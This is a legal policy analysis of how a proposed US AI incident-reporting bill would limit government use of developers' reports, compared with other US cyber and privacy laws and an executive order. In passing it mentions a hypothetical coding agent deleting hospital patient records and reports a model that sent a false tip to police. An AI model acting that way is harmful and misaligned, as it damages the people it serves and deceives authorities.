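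The same protection covers any communication or material created "for the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. A first draft of the report qualifies, but server logs and an engineer's email from the week before the incident do not, because they were not created for the report. An analysis of the root cause is harder to classify. If engineers wrote it to repair the fault and lawyers then attached it to the report, it had two purposes and is not protected. A company could try to write separate versions for repairs and for the government, but the repair version would still contain most of what a plaintiff wants.

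Subparagraph (B) protects information and binds only governments. No federal, state or local government could regulate the developer, or bring an enforcement action against it, using what the developer submitted. A Federal Trade Commission lawyer who drafted a complaint from the facts in a report would violate this rule even if the complaint didn't quote the report and the report never reached a court.

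Three exceptions follow in subparagraph (C):

- **The safety exception.** The Secretary of Commerce "or any other agency" may use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- **The compliance exception.** The government may use a report to decide whether the developer obeyed the bill's own requirements, and to enforce them.
- **The independent-source rule.** Anyone may still be held liable for the underlying incident, conduct or capability if information obtained independently of the report can establish that liability.

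The safety exception applies only to federal bodies, because the U.S. House of Representatives text takes its definition of "agency" from a statute that covers federal authorities. A state emergency office therefore could not use a report to order the developer to change a dangerous model, but it could use the report to warn hospitals about the model, since a warning is neither regulation nor an enforcement action.

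Because of the compliance exception, the use restriction does not protect the discovery date in a late report. A developer must report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event has occurred, and the report must give the date or approximate period of discovery. If a company discovers a theft of model weights on 1 March and reports it on 20 March, the report shows that it was 12 days late. The maximum penalty is $2 million a day, which would come to $24 million. A late developer therefore has more reason to be vague about the discovery date than about any other fact in the report.

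Subparagraph (A) could also block the prosecution of a developer that lies in its report. Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime under section 1001 of the federal criminal code. To prove it, prosecutors would have to show the jury the false report, but subparagraph (A) bars the report from criminal cases against the developer. The compliance exception allows enforcement only of "this section", meaning the reporting law, not section 1001. The independent-source rule preserves liability for the underlying incident, but not for the false report. Commerce could presumably fine the company for an inadequate report, and a court might stretch the compliance exception to cover a prosecution, but an express exception for false statements would be safer.

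### Whether Commerce could restrict a model

Suppose a developer reports that its newest model can find and exploit flaws in power-grid software, and the Commerce Department wants the model withdrawn until the developer adds safeguards. Subparagraph (B) forbids the department to use that information to "regulate" the developer, but the safety exception lets the department use it to "mitigate" the risk. An order to withdraw the model would both regulate the developer and mitigate the risk.

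Something similar happened on 12 June 2026, when Commerce used its export-control powers to prohibit Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) explains that, in practice, the order required the company to end all public access. Bullock objected that the government had improvised under powers never designed for AI models and had given the company no due process. H.R. 9477 would let Commerce require corrective action only to enforce the reporting law, so the department would still need another statute to restrict a model.

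If Commerce had that authority, the text suggests it could use the report. The exceptions begin "Nothing in this paragraph may", and the ban on regulating is in the same paragraph, so the safety exception overrides the ban.

A developer would answer that this reading leaves almost nothing of the ban. Most of what developers must report under the bill is covered because it could endanger national security or public safety. If any response to such a danger qualifies, Commerce could use nearly every report to regulate. Courts try to avoid readings that deprive a clause of effect, and "respond to" and "mitigate" could instead refer to warnings, software fixes and technical help.

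Even under the broader reading, the ban would stop an agency from fining the developer for what had already happened, or from using a report on grid software to impose unrelated privacy rules. The better view is probably that Commerce could restrict a model to prevent a continuing danger but could not punish the company for having created it. A lawsuit for an injunction is harder to classify, because it is an enforcement action meant to prevent future harm. Congress could settle the matter by stating whether the safety exception includes orders that limit a model's development or use.

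Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and nothing in the bill would stop the Secretary from relying on the developer's own report. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. A developer that asked for a hearing within 10 days would be entitled to see all the information behind the order, and Commerce would have to show that adequate evidence supported it. Section 8 would be the only lawful way for the executive branch to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an export-control order made for that reason without following section 8 would be unenforceable.

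### Following a lead from a protected report

Derivative use means using a protected report as a lead to other evidence. Suppose a developer tells Commerce that its coding agent deleted patient records at a chain of hospitals, and that engineers had twice warned managers about the fault. H.R. 9477 would let Commerce share the report with the Federal Trade Commission, which could then use its own powers to demand the engineers' emails. Subparagraph (A) does not protect the emails, because they are ordinary business records. But it is much less certain that the commission would have obtained them "independently of the report."

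On the looser interpretation, it did. The emails came from the company's servers and prove the warnings without the report. H.R. 9477 also lacks the explicit ban on derivative use that Congress included in the federal immunity statute. That statute lets prosecutors compel a witness to testify, but bars them from using the testimony, or anything "directly or indirectly derived" from it, against the witness.

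On the stricter interpretation, the emails are not independent of the report, because the commission would never have asked for them without it. Subparagraph (B) supports this view because it forbids a government to use the information "to bring an enforcement action", and choosing whom to investigate is a use of that kind. The looser interpretation would also leave developers with very little protection, because almost every fact in an incident report exists somewhere in the company's logs or email.

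The stricter interpretation fits the bill's wording better for government enforcement. The argument for it is weaker against private plaintiffs, because subparagraph (B) does not bind them. They would rarely see a report anyway, and could demand the emails through ordinary discovery.

The case is easy under either interpretation if a hospital complained to the commission a week before the developer filed its report, because the commission then has its own source. If the complaint arrived a month after the report, the commission would need to show that it would have acted on the complaint alone. An agency can prepare to show this by recording when each piece of evidence arrived and assigning the case to staff who have never read the report.

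H.R. 9477 does not specify who must prove independence. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), prosecutors who charge a witness they earlier compelled to testify must prove that all their evidence came from a wholly independent source, but that rule rests on the privilege against self-incrimination, which companies lack. In *FTC v. Morton Salt* (1948), however, the Supreme Court said that a party relying on an exception to a statutory prohibition generally has to prove that it applies. That favours developers, because the government would be the party relying on the exception.

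The government could respond that a developer asking a court to exclude evidence should first offer some reason to think the evidence is tainted. The Court took that approach to illegal electronic surveillance in *Alderman v. United States* (1969). The defendant had to produce specific evidence of taint, and the government then had to prove that its evidence was untainted. A court could reasonably do the same here. The developer would show that the agency had the report before it opened the investigation, and the agency, which knows how its investigation began, would then have to prove its source. Drafters could add this rule to the bill in one sentence.

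It also matters here whether subpoenaed records count as "submitted", which is unclear. If they do, subpoenaing the logs behind a report would turn unprotected business records into protected ones. If they do not, Commerce could read a report, subpoena the underlying logs and offer them to another agency as independent evidence. The bill needs a separate rule for information that Commerce obtains by compulsion.

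### The Latta amendment's single purpose

H.R. 9477 lists forbidden uses and does not restrict others. In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed the opposite method for a much narrower kind of submission. His antitrust proposal appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

Competitors that agree to delay a product may be breaking antitrust law, even if they fear that the product is dangerous. Latta's amendment would let AI companies coordinate a delay to reduce serious security risks if they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing. The notice would have to describe the specific risk and the scope of the planned restriction, so these two antitrust enforcers would receive an account of an agreement between competitors.

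In return, the government could use the notice "solely" to consider and seek an injunction against collaboration that violates the antitrust laws. It could seek one if it determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts. The notice could not support a fine, a criminal charge or a consumer-protection case. The restriction would also cover information derived from the notice that would reveal its substance, such as an official's summary. Evidence that investigators found by following up the notice might not reveal its substance, but because of the word "solely", they still could not use the notice as a lead for a different kind of case.

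A single permitted purpose is much easier to apply than H.R. 9477's rules because an official does not have to decide what "regulate" means, but it is also rigid. If a notice disclosed that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, the amendment's wording would not let the Attorney General use that information to protect the public. A drafter who used the same method for incident reports would have to add a safety purpose, and defining that purpose would raise the same problem as defining "regulate".

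The amendment does assign a burden of proof on a different point. A company that claims the antitrust exemption must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it acted in good faith and exclusively for the permitted purpose. The company knows more about its motives than anyone else does, just as an agency knows most about how its investigation began.

### CIRCIA's treatment of cyber incidents

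Congress has already enacted protections for cyber incident reports that are much like those in H.R. 9477. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA, will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Its restrictions on how those reports may be used are in section 681e of title 6 of the US Code.

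The reporting duty is not yet in force because it depends on a regulation that CISA has not issued. CISA missed Congress's deadline and then aimed for September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026), so nobody yet knows how well the protections work in a mandatory system.

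H.R. 9477 closely copies CIRCIA's evidence rule, including the phrase "sole purpose". CIRCIA expressly adds that the rule creates no defence to discovery of other records, so a company cannot withhold its logs by describing them in a report. The two differ more on government use. CIRCIA gives federal agencies a list of permitted purposes, such as identifying a vulnerability or responding to a specific threat of death. It separately forbids governments to use information they obtained "solely" through a company's report to CISA to regulate that company, including through enforcement.

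CIRCIA's ban covers only information that a regulator obtained "solely" through a report, so it does not apply to a fact the regulator also learns from a customer. But it is unclear whether CIRCIA lets the regulator use the report to find that customer.

CIRCIA is more precise than H.R. 9477 in other ways that AI drafters could borrow:

- It lets agencies use reports to inform general cybersecurity regulations. H.R. 9477 has no equivalent, so a developer could argue that Commerce may not tighten a rule for the whole industry after reading that developer's report.
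- It lifts the ban on regulatory use for a regulator that expressly accepts reports to CISA in place of its own. That regulator would otherwise lose information it was already entitled to receive.
- It treats compelled information differently. If a company fails to report and CISA has to subpoena the facts, CISA may pass the response to the Attorney General or a regulator for prosecution or enforcement.

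The subpoena rule gives companies a reason to report on time, because those that wait for a subpoena can lose their protection. H.R. 9477 would fine a developer for reporting late but would apparently give the late report the same use protection as one filed on time.

### Whether developers should have this protection

The main argument for a use restriction is that without one, developers will report less, and later. H.R. 9477's seven-day deadline would often arrive before engineers understood what had happened. A company that expected a lawsuit would want its lawyers to remove guesses about the cause from the report, even though an early guess may be what another developer needs to prevent the same failure. The bill directs Commerce to write rules that let companies report with incomplete facts and correct them later. Developers would be reluctant to do that if every correction could serve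 as evidence that the first version was false.

The argument is strongest for near misses. When an incident injures nobody and stays within the developer's systems, the developer may be the only one who knows about it. If the developer doesn't report it, officials have nothing to investigate. Hoefer notes that the think tank GovAI has recommended extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports.

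Penalties are more effective at getting companies to file reports than at making those reports frank. H.R. 9477 would make reporting compulsory, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, so critics can fairly argue that developers should not also need a reward for filing. Commerce can tell that a report is missing if the incident becomes public, but it will have much more trouble noticing that a company left an engineer's suspicion out of a report that otherwise looks complete. How much legal protection changes what companies report is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between industries.

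Protection also cannot speed up a report about something the company has not noticed. In another episode that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew what its model had done, so better monitoring would have helped where a use restriction would not.

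The main objection to protection is that it could shield misconduct. For example, a developer's managers might know that a safeguard is broken, release the model anyway and file a prompt, truthful report after someone is hurt. Under the stricter interpretation of the independent-source rule, an enforcement agency that learned of the managers' decision only from the report could not act on it. A developer might even report damaging facts early so that it could later accuse investigators of relying on them.

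Supporters would answer that H.R. 9477 protects the report but leaves the company liable. The logs and emails still exist, and a victim, customer or employee may lead an agency to them. This argument is persuasive when the harm is visible. But when the harm is hidden, the report may be the only source, and protecting it then makes the company in practice immune from government enforcement. In those cases, the government was also least likely to learn anything without a report. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how many such reports companies would have filed without it.

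Injured people have a separate complaint, because they did not agree to the bargain and would lose access to potentially valuable evidence. In October 2026, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law would help plaintiffs less if H.R. 9477 kept a developer's most candid account of the incident out of court.

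Congress could keep most of the benefit with narrower protection. It could bar governments and plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but expressly allow agencies to follow leads from it. This would preserve some protection for candid guesses while leaving provable misconduct open to punishment. However, a developer's lawyers would again treat each report as the possible start of an investigation. Alternatively, Congress could keep the stricter ban on leads and withdraw it when a developer lied, deliberately reported late or knowingly released a model with a dangerous fault. The exception for knowing release would need careful wording, because an agency would have to be able to use the report to show that the exception applied.

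## Using a submission to investigate other people

H.R. 9477 limits the use of a report against the developer that filed it, but many reports will name other people. A report on stolen model weights may name the suspected hacker, or an employee who copied the weights to a personal drive. A report on a dangerous capability may name the customer who used it to seek help with a weapon. The House text requires a developer to identify any "known or suspected threat actor" it knows of, so the developer would often have to accuse someone.

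### The people H.R. 9477 leaves unprotected

Subparagraph (A) keeps a report out of proceedings against the developer "that submitted the report". It does not apply to a hacker's trial, so the prosecutors could offer the report as evidence and the hacker's lawyers could demand a copy. Subparagraph (B), which restricts regulation and enforcement, also protects only the developer. Commerce could send the report to the FBI, which could open an investigation of the hacker based on the report alone.

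The independent-source rule doesn't require prosecutors to have independent evidence against the hacker, though the hacker's lawyers might argue that the words "any person" cover everyone. The rule is an exception to the two prohibitions, and neither prohibition applies to the hacker.

A developer's own staff could also face investigation. If a report reveals that an executive hid a broken safeguard from investors, prosecutors could use it against the executive but not against the company. Staff who expect this will be less frank with the colleagues who write the report.

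A drafting gap in subparagraph (B) might protect a company that a rival has reported. Suppose a developer reports that a competitor copied its model by sending it millions of queries and training on the answers, a practice called distillation. Subparagraph (B) bars enforcement against "the covered model developer" without adding "that submitted the report", so a competitor that also trains covered models could claim the protection. The claim is weak, because "the" most naturally refers to the company that filed the report, but repeating those four words in subparagraph (B) would rule it out.

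An employee accused of leaking may have a defence. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity from trade-secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosure to a journalist. An official should therefore find out who received the information before treating the employee as a thief.

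People whom a developer names by mistake have few remedies. H.R. 9477 would keep their names out of public records. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally lets US citizens and permanent residents see and correct federal files about themselves, but only if the agency retrieves those files by name or another personal identifier. The Act would not cover a Commerce database that staff search only by incident number, and agencies can exempt many law-enforcement files from these rights.

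### The closed list in the 2015 cybersecurity law

Congress gave third parties more protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, but separate from the agency CISA). The law lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that is attacking them, with the government and each other.

The 2015 law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6*, lets federal agencies use shared indicators "solely" for these purposes:

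- protecting information systems and the data on them;
- identifying a cybersecurity threat, including its source, or a security vulnerability;
- responding to, preventing or mitigating a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, including a terrorist act or the use of a weapon of mass destruction;
- responding to, investigating, prosecuting or preventing a serious threat to a minor, including sexual exploitation;
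- preventing, investigating, disrupting or prosecuting crimes that arise from a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, as well as computer fraud, identity theft, espionage and trade-secret offences.

Agencies may not keep, disclose or use the indicators for anything else. State and local police must follow the same list.

Suppose the logs of a cyberattack happen to show a customer arranging to bribe a building inspector. The 2015 law would not let an agency use those logs to prosecute the bribery, but H.R. 9477 would put no such limit on a report containing the same facts. The 2015 law's list would still allow prosecution of someone who hacked into a developer's systems to steal weights. It would also cover a customer seeking a weapon, if the threat was specific, and an employee who leaked documents, if they contained trade secrets.

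The 2015 law is also meant to keep irrelevant personal information out of the government's files. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove, by hand or with software, any information that is not directly related to a cybersecurity threat and that the company knows identifies a specific person. Federal agencies must make the same check before they share an indicator, according to the U.S. Code, and must have procedures for notifying US persons whose information they shared unlawfully. H.R. 9477 imposes no equivalent duty, so a developer could attach a customer's whole chat history even if one page would be enough.

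Governments may not use the indicators to regulate the lawful activities of "any non-Federal entity" or to bring enforcement actions over those activities. This protects other companies as well as the one that shared the information. A regulator with specific authority over cybersecurity threats may still use the indicators to inform rules about information systems.

The 2015 law would need changes before it could serve as a model for AI reports. A conversation about nerve agents is usually not a cyber threat indicator, so the closed list would not apply to it. The law also does not restrict ordinary crime reporting, so a developer can take evidence of a theft straight to the FBI. Michael Daniel, who leads the industry group Cyber Threat Alliance, said the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but should expressly include distillation attacks, according to Roll Call's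 *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A drafter adapting the list would also have to decide which weapons offences to add.

The 2015 law is in force under a stopgap that lasts until 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The law had expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress then renewed it retroactively for a year in February 2026, before the stopgap, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend it again (Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants it to restrict government pressure on social media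 companies.

PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1510* shows that the law's sunset clause keeps the rules in effect for information obtained before a lapse, so officials would still be restricted in how they use old indicators. Companies that share new information during a lapse have no such assurance unless Congress again makes the renewal retroactive.

### When a developer may hand over a customer's conversations

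The Stored Communications Act of 1986, in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, limits what communications and online storage companies may tell the government about their customers. Unless an exception applies, they may not volunteer the contents of a customer's communications or the customer's name. The Act does not protect an outside hacker who never had an account. It probably does not protect an employee's messages on an internal company system either, because the company does not offer that system to the public.

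Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers chatbots. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Act covers prompts and responses, because courts have long treated search queries and information typed into web forms as the contents of communications. A federal agent cited the Act when seeking a 2025 warrant for ChatGPT data. However, Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* concludes that the Act probably does not cover consumer chatbots.

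The Act's wording partly supports the sceptics. One part of the Act does not protect stored data if the provider may access the contents to provide services other than storage and processing. A developer that trains new models on its customers' chats arguably does more than store and process them. Even so, a cautious developer would assume that the Act applies, because a customer can sue over an unlawful disclosure.

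| Information about a customer | When the provider may volunteer it to the government | What the government needs to demand it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | With consent; to protect the provider's own rights or property; in an emergency; or, to law enforcement only, if the provider came across evidence of a crime inadvertently | A warrant, in practice |
| Other account records | With consent; to protect the provider's own rights or property; or in an emergency | A court order based on specific facts, or a warrant |
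| Name, address, connection times, network address and payment details | With consent; to protect the provider's own rights or property; or in an emergency | A subpoena |

The emergency exception applies if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception for evidence of a crime applies only if the provider obtained the evidence "inadvertently" and discloses it to a law enforcement agency. A developer whose software scans chats for weapons requests may not have obtained them inadvertently, because it was looking for them. A Commerce office that collects incident reports may not count as a law enforcement agency.

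The U.S. Code allows the government to obtain some of a customer's content with a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant for stored email, as Best Lawyers explains. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives police a user's content. xAI's policy is less clear, according to Pfefferkorn, because it also mentions subpoenas.

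H.R. 9477 could require developers to disclose information that the Stored Communications Act forbids them to disclose. The bill would require them to name suspected threat actors, and the Act has no general exception for reports that another law requires. Congress avoided this problem in CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incident reports, which does not require providers to disclose anything that the Stored Communications Act forbids (PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §681e*). H.R. 9477 has no such clause. A court would probably try to give effect to both laws by requiring the developer to name only those customers whom the Stored Communications Act lets it name.

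The 2015 law already resolves the conflict for cyberattacks. It permits companies to share threat indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a developer can report the network address of a customer who is attacking its systems.

### When a developer becomes an agent of the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a developer's employee reads a customer's chat to enforce the company's rules and then tells the police, the government has not searched anything. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the police may look at what the employee already saw. But if the government is sufficiently involved in the employee's search, a court will treat the company as the government's agent.

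The Supreme Court explained how a regulation can have that effect in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railroads to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and permitted tests in some other situations. The Court held that even the optional tests were subject to the Fourth Amendment, because the government had removed legal barriers to testing and had made plain that it wanted the tests and access to their results. The Court still upheld the rules as reasonable.

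The closest comparison for AI developers is the federal law on child sexual abuse material. It requires online companies to report such material when they know about it, but expressly does not require them to look for it. Federal appeals courts have held that this reporting duty alone does not make a company a government agent, for example in *United States v. Richardson* (2010), which involved AOL.

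H.R. 9477 works similarly. A developer's duty begins when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred, and the bill does not require it to search customers' chats. But the bill gives Commerce broad power to make regulations. If Commerce required developers to scan every conversation for weapons requests and keep the results for the police, a defendant would have a strong argument under *Skinner*. Congress could reduce the risk by stating in the bill that developers need not monitor their customers. The 2015 cybersecurity law largely avoids the issue because it does not let federal agencies require companies to share information.

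An investigator can create the same problem with a phone call. If a developer reports one conversation and the investigator then asks one of its employees to look through the customer's other chats, that probably counts as a government search.

A customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the chats. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found in May that no federal court appeared to have decided how the doctrine applies to chat histories. In June, the Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding 6–3 that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location data from a company (WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026)).

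Best Lawyers regards *Warshak* as a better authority for chats than *Chatrie*, which concerned location. Chats, like emails, can contain a person's private thoughts. According to O'Melveny, however, a New York federal judge found in *United States v. Heppner* that a user of Anthropic's Claude had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, partly because the company's privacy policy allowed disclosure to government authorities. That ruling concerned legal privilege, which depends on confidentiality, and did not decide whether police need a warrant. Until higher courts settle the matter, an investigator takes much less risk by getting a warrant.

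Even if a report omits a customer's name, quoting a distinctive prompt could help investigators obtain a warrant for the customer's identity. In September 2025, federal investigators knew a child-exploitation suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service, investigators used that prompt to obtain a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account.

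Investigators use such "reverse" warrants to start with a piece of data and find the person behind it. In *Chatrie*, police used one to look for phones near a robbery, and the Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether it was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026)). A search for one unusual sentence will usually affect fewer innocent people than a search for everyone who asked about a common chemical.

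### What the defence may see

Once prosecutors charge someone, they may have to disclose a developer's confidential information to the defence. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), they must disclose evidence that is favourable to the defendant and important to guilt or punishment. Federal criminal rules also entitle the defendant to government-held documents that are material to preparing a defence. These duties apply even if the information is exempt from disclosure under FOIA.

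The *Brady* duty extends to information known to others acting on the government's behalf in the case, as the Supreme Court held in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995). Prosecutors would probably have to check Commerce's files too if its experts helped the FBI interpret a report, but this is less certain if Commerce only forwarded the report.

Material that only the developer holds is harder to obtain. The defence can ask for a subpoena, but must identify specific, relevant and admissible evidence. The Stored Communications Act is a further obstacle if the defence wants other customers' chats. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* notes that the Act has exceptions for law enforcement. But in *Facebook v. Wint* (2019), the highest court in Washington, DC, held that the Act bars a provider from complying with a criminal defendant's subpoena for users' communications.

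A judge can limit the damage to the developer with a protective order. It might let defence lawyers and their experts read a document in a secure room but forbid them to copy it or show it to a competitor. In a trade-secret prosecution, such as one over stolen model weights, the secret's owner also has a statutory right to explain its interest to the judge under seal before the judge orders disclosure. In a weapons case, the developer would have to ask the judge for similar treatment.

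The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 provides a separate process for classified information. It does not cover a trade secret unless the government has properly classified it. The process has several steps:

1. Before trial, prosecutors may ask the judge to let them remove classified details from documents they owe the defence, or to replace the documents with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts.
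2. If the defence expects to disclose classified information, it must notify the prosecutors and the court.
3. The judge holds a hearing, closed if the Attorney General certifies that it needs to be, to decide what the defence may use.
4. Prosecutors may again propose a substitute, which the judge must accept if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to mount a defence.
5. If no substitute is adequate and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the judge will ordinarily dismiss the charges, but may choose a lesser remedy, such as striking a witness's testimony.

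### A suspected weapons user

Suppose H.R. 9477 is law and a developer's software flags 60 of a customer's conversations. An employee reads three, in which the customer asks how to make a nerve agent, the model gives apparently workable instructions, and the customer mentions buying an ingredient and choosing a train station. The developer sends Commerce the customer's name and all 60 conversations, and Commerce forwards them to an FBI agent. The model's answer suggests a capability that the developer must report. If the model had refused, the bill probably would not have required a report.

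The Stored Communications Act's emergency exception should cover the name and the three conversations. It is a weaker basis for sending the other 57, because nobody at the company knew whether they concerned the emergency. If sending them was unlawful, the customer could sue the developer. But the Act doesn't give the customer a right to have the conversations excluded from a trial, so the defence would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment for that.

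**What the agent may read.** The agent may read the three conversations because the employee had already read them, assuming the developer was acting on its own initiative. For the other 57, the agent should get a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had flagged four images that no employee had opened, and a federal appeals court held that an officer needed a warrant to open them. Other appeals courts have allowed officers to open flagged files, but in those cases the software had matched them to files already known to be illegal. Such a match is more certain than a software estimate that a conversation is about weapons. If an attack might be hours away, the agent could read all 60 immediately under the emergency exception to the warrant requirement.

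**What the agent may use as a lead.** H.R. 9477 does not prevent the agent from following up on the report. The agent can cite the three conversations in a warrant application, subpoena the customer's payment details and question chemical suppliers. The agent can also require the developer to preserve the account's records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. If the agent unlawfully reads the other conversations first, a court may exclude them and any evidence they led to, so the agent should record what each step relied on.

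**What the jury may see.** Prosecutors would normally use a copy of the conversations obtained with a warrant, and a certificate from the developer that the records are genuine. The customer's messages are admissible as a defendant's own statements. The model's replies are not statements by a person, so the hearsay rule should not exclude them. The report itself is harder to admit because it contains an employee's accusation. If the employee wrote it mainly to help a prosecution, the Constitution entitles the customer to cross-examine the employee. Prosecutors would do better to call the employee as a witness.

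The customer might claim to have been researching a thriller. If some of the 57 conversations contain draft chapters, those conversations support the claim, and prosecutors would probably have to disclose them. The defence may also want evidence that the instructions would not have worked. The judge could release the developer's tests under a protective order and black out the quantities in the jury's copy. If a government laboratory's test is classified, prosecutors might instead admit that the instructions would have failed. That would not necessarily clear the customer, because someone can be guilty of attempting to make a weapon even if the recipe is wrong.

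## Using a submission for national security

The FBI usually reads a report about a nerve agent to find one suspect. Intelligence and defence agencies may want the same report for other reasons, and officials can describe nearly all of them as "national security", from warning a hospital about an attack to breaking into a foreign government's computers.

### Five purposes for one report

Suppose a developer tells the government that its unreleased model has found a previously unknown flaw in a popular internet router, and that someone has tried to copy the model's weights. Officials could use the report in at least five ways.

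**Warning and defence.** Officials could warn the manufacturer of the router and the utilities that use it. The Trade Secrets Act restricts what officials may disclose about the developer, but they can usually describe the flaw without explaining how the model found it. The developer would expect this use and would probably want it.

**Catching spies.** Counterintelligence officers could try to identify whoever stole or tried to steal the model weights. The law generally permits this too, although the Stored Communications Act and the Fourth Amendment limit what officers may collect about the developer's customers. A developer would expect this search but may be less prepared for questions about its own foreign employees.

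**Export controls.** The Commerce Department could use a developer's report to decide to bar foreigners from having the model. It would need authority under an export-control statute to issue that order, but no general rule stops it from relying on the report. A company that volunteered the report to help protect routers might not expect to lose its foreign customers because of it.

**Government purchasing.** The Defense Department might want to buy a model this good at finding flaws, or it might avoid a supplier that nearly lost its weights. Even H.R. 9477's use restriction would probably not stop the Department from avoiding the supplier, because declining to buy is neither regulation nor an enforcement action. A company that sells to the military expects officials to check its security, but not necessarily by reading a report the company wrote for a safety agency.

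**Offensive operations.** The NSA could keep the flaw secret and use it to enter foreign networks, or run the model to look for more flaws. The operation would need legal authority, but the general confidentiality rules would not stop the agency from using what it had learned. Developers are least likely to expect this use. Keeping the flaw from the manufacturer also leaves the router open to any criminal who finds it.

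If a developer reports a flaw as a threat indicator under the 2015 cybersecurity law, agencies could not use it to break into foreign networks, because the law allows them to use indicators only for the purposes it lists and this is not one of them. H.R. 9477 would not prevent this use, because the bill restricts only uses against the reporting company and has an exception for national security.

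### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to design the arrangement: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA). They had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

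The order works in three steps:

1. The departments create a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations, and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
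3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which could be weeks before the public launch. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it. Officials are only required to share assessments "as appropriate", and because the tests are classified, a developer could learn that its model is covered without learning which test result qualified it.

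The order deals only very briefly with the government's use of the model. It makes access subject to suitable requirements on secrecy, security, the developer's intellectual property and "use". The word "use" shows that the drafters expected some limit on what the government could use the model for, as well as on secrecy. But the order does not state the limit, and a closing clause provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that wants a binding restriction therefore has to get it in a signed agreement.

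The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the review period is meant to give agencies time to probe models for both offensive and defensive cyber applications. The order never uses the word "offensive", and measuring how well a model attacks a system is different from using the model to attack someone. But the NSA both spies on foreign networks and helps protect American military and intelligence systems. If a test produces a list of flaws in real software, the agency has a reason to want it for either purpose.

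The order also created a clearinghouse through which the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and volunteers from industry find software flaws and coordinate the patches. The programme is defensive, so a developer that reported flaws to it would expect it to tell the manufacturers. The order does not address whether the NSA may exploit a flaw while the manufacturer is still working on a patch.

### The unpublished August framework

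The White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August, and those present agreed to it. The White House had still not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

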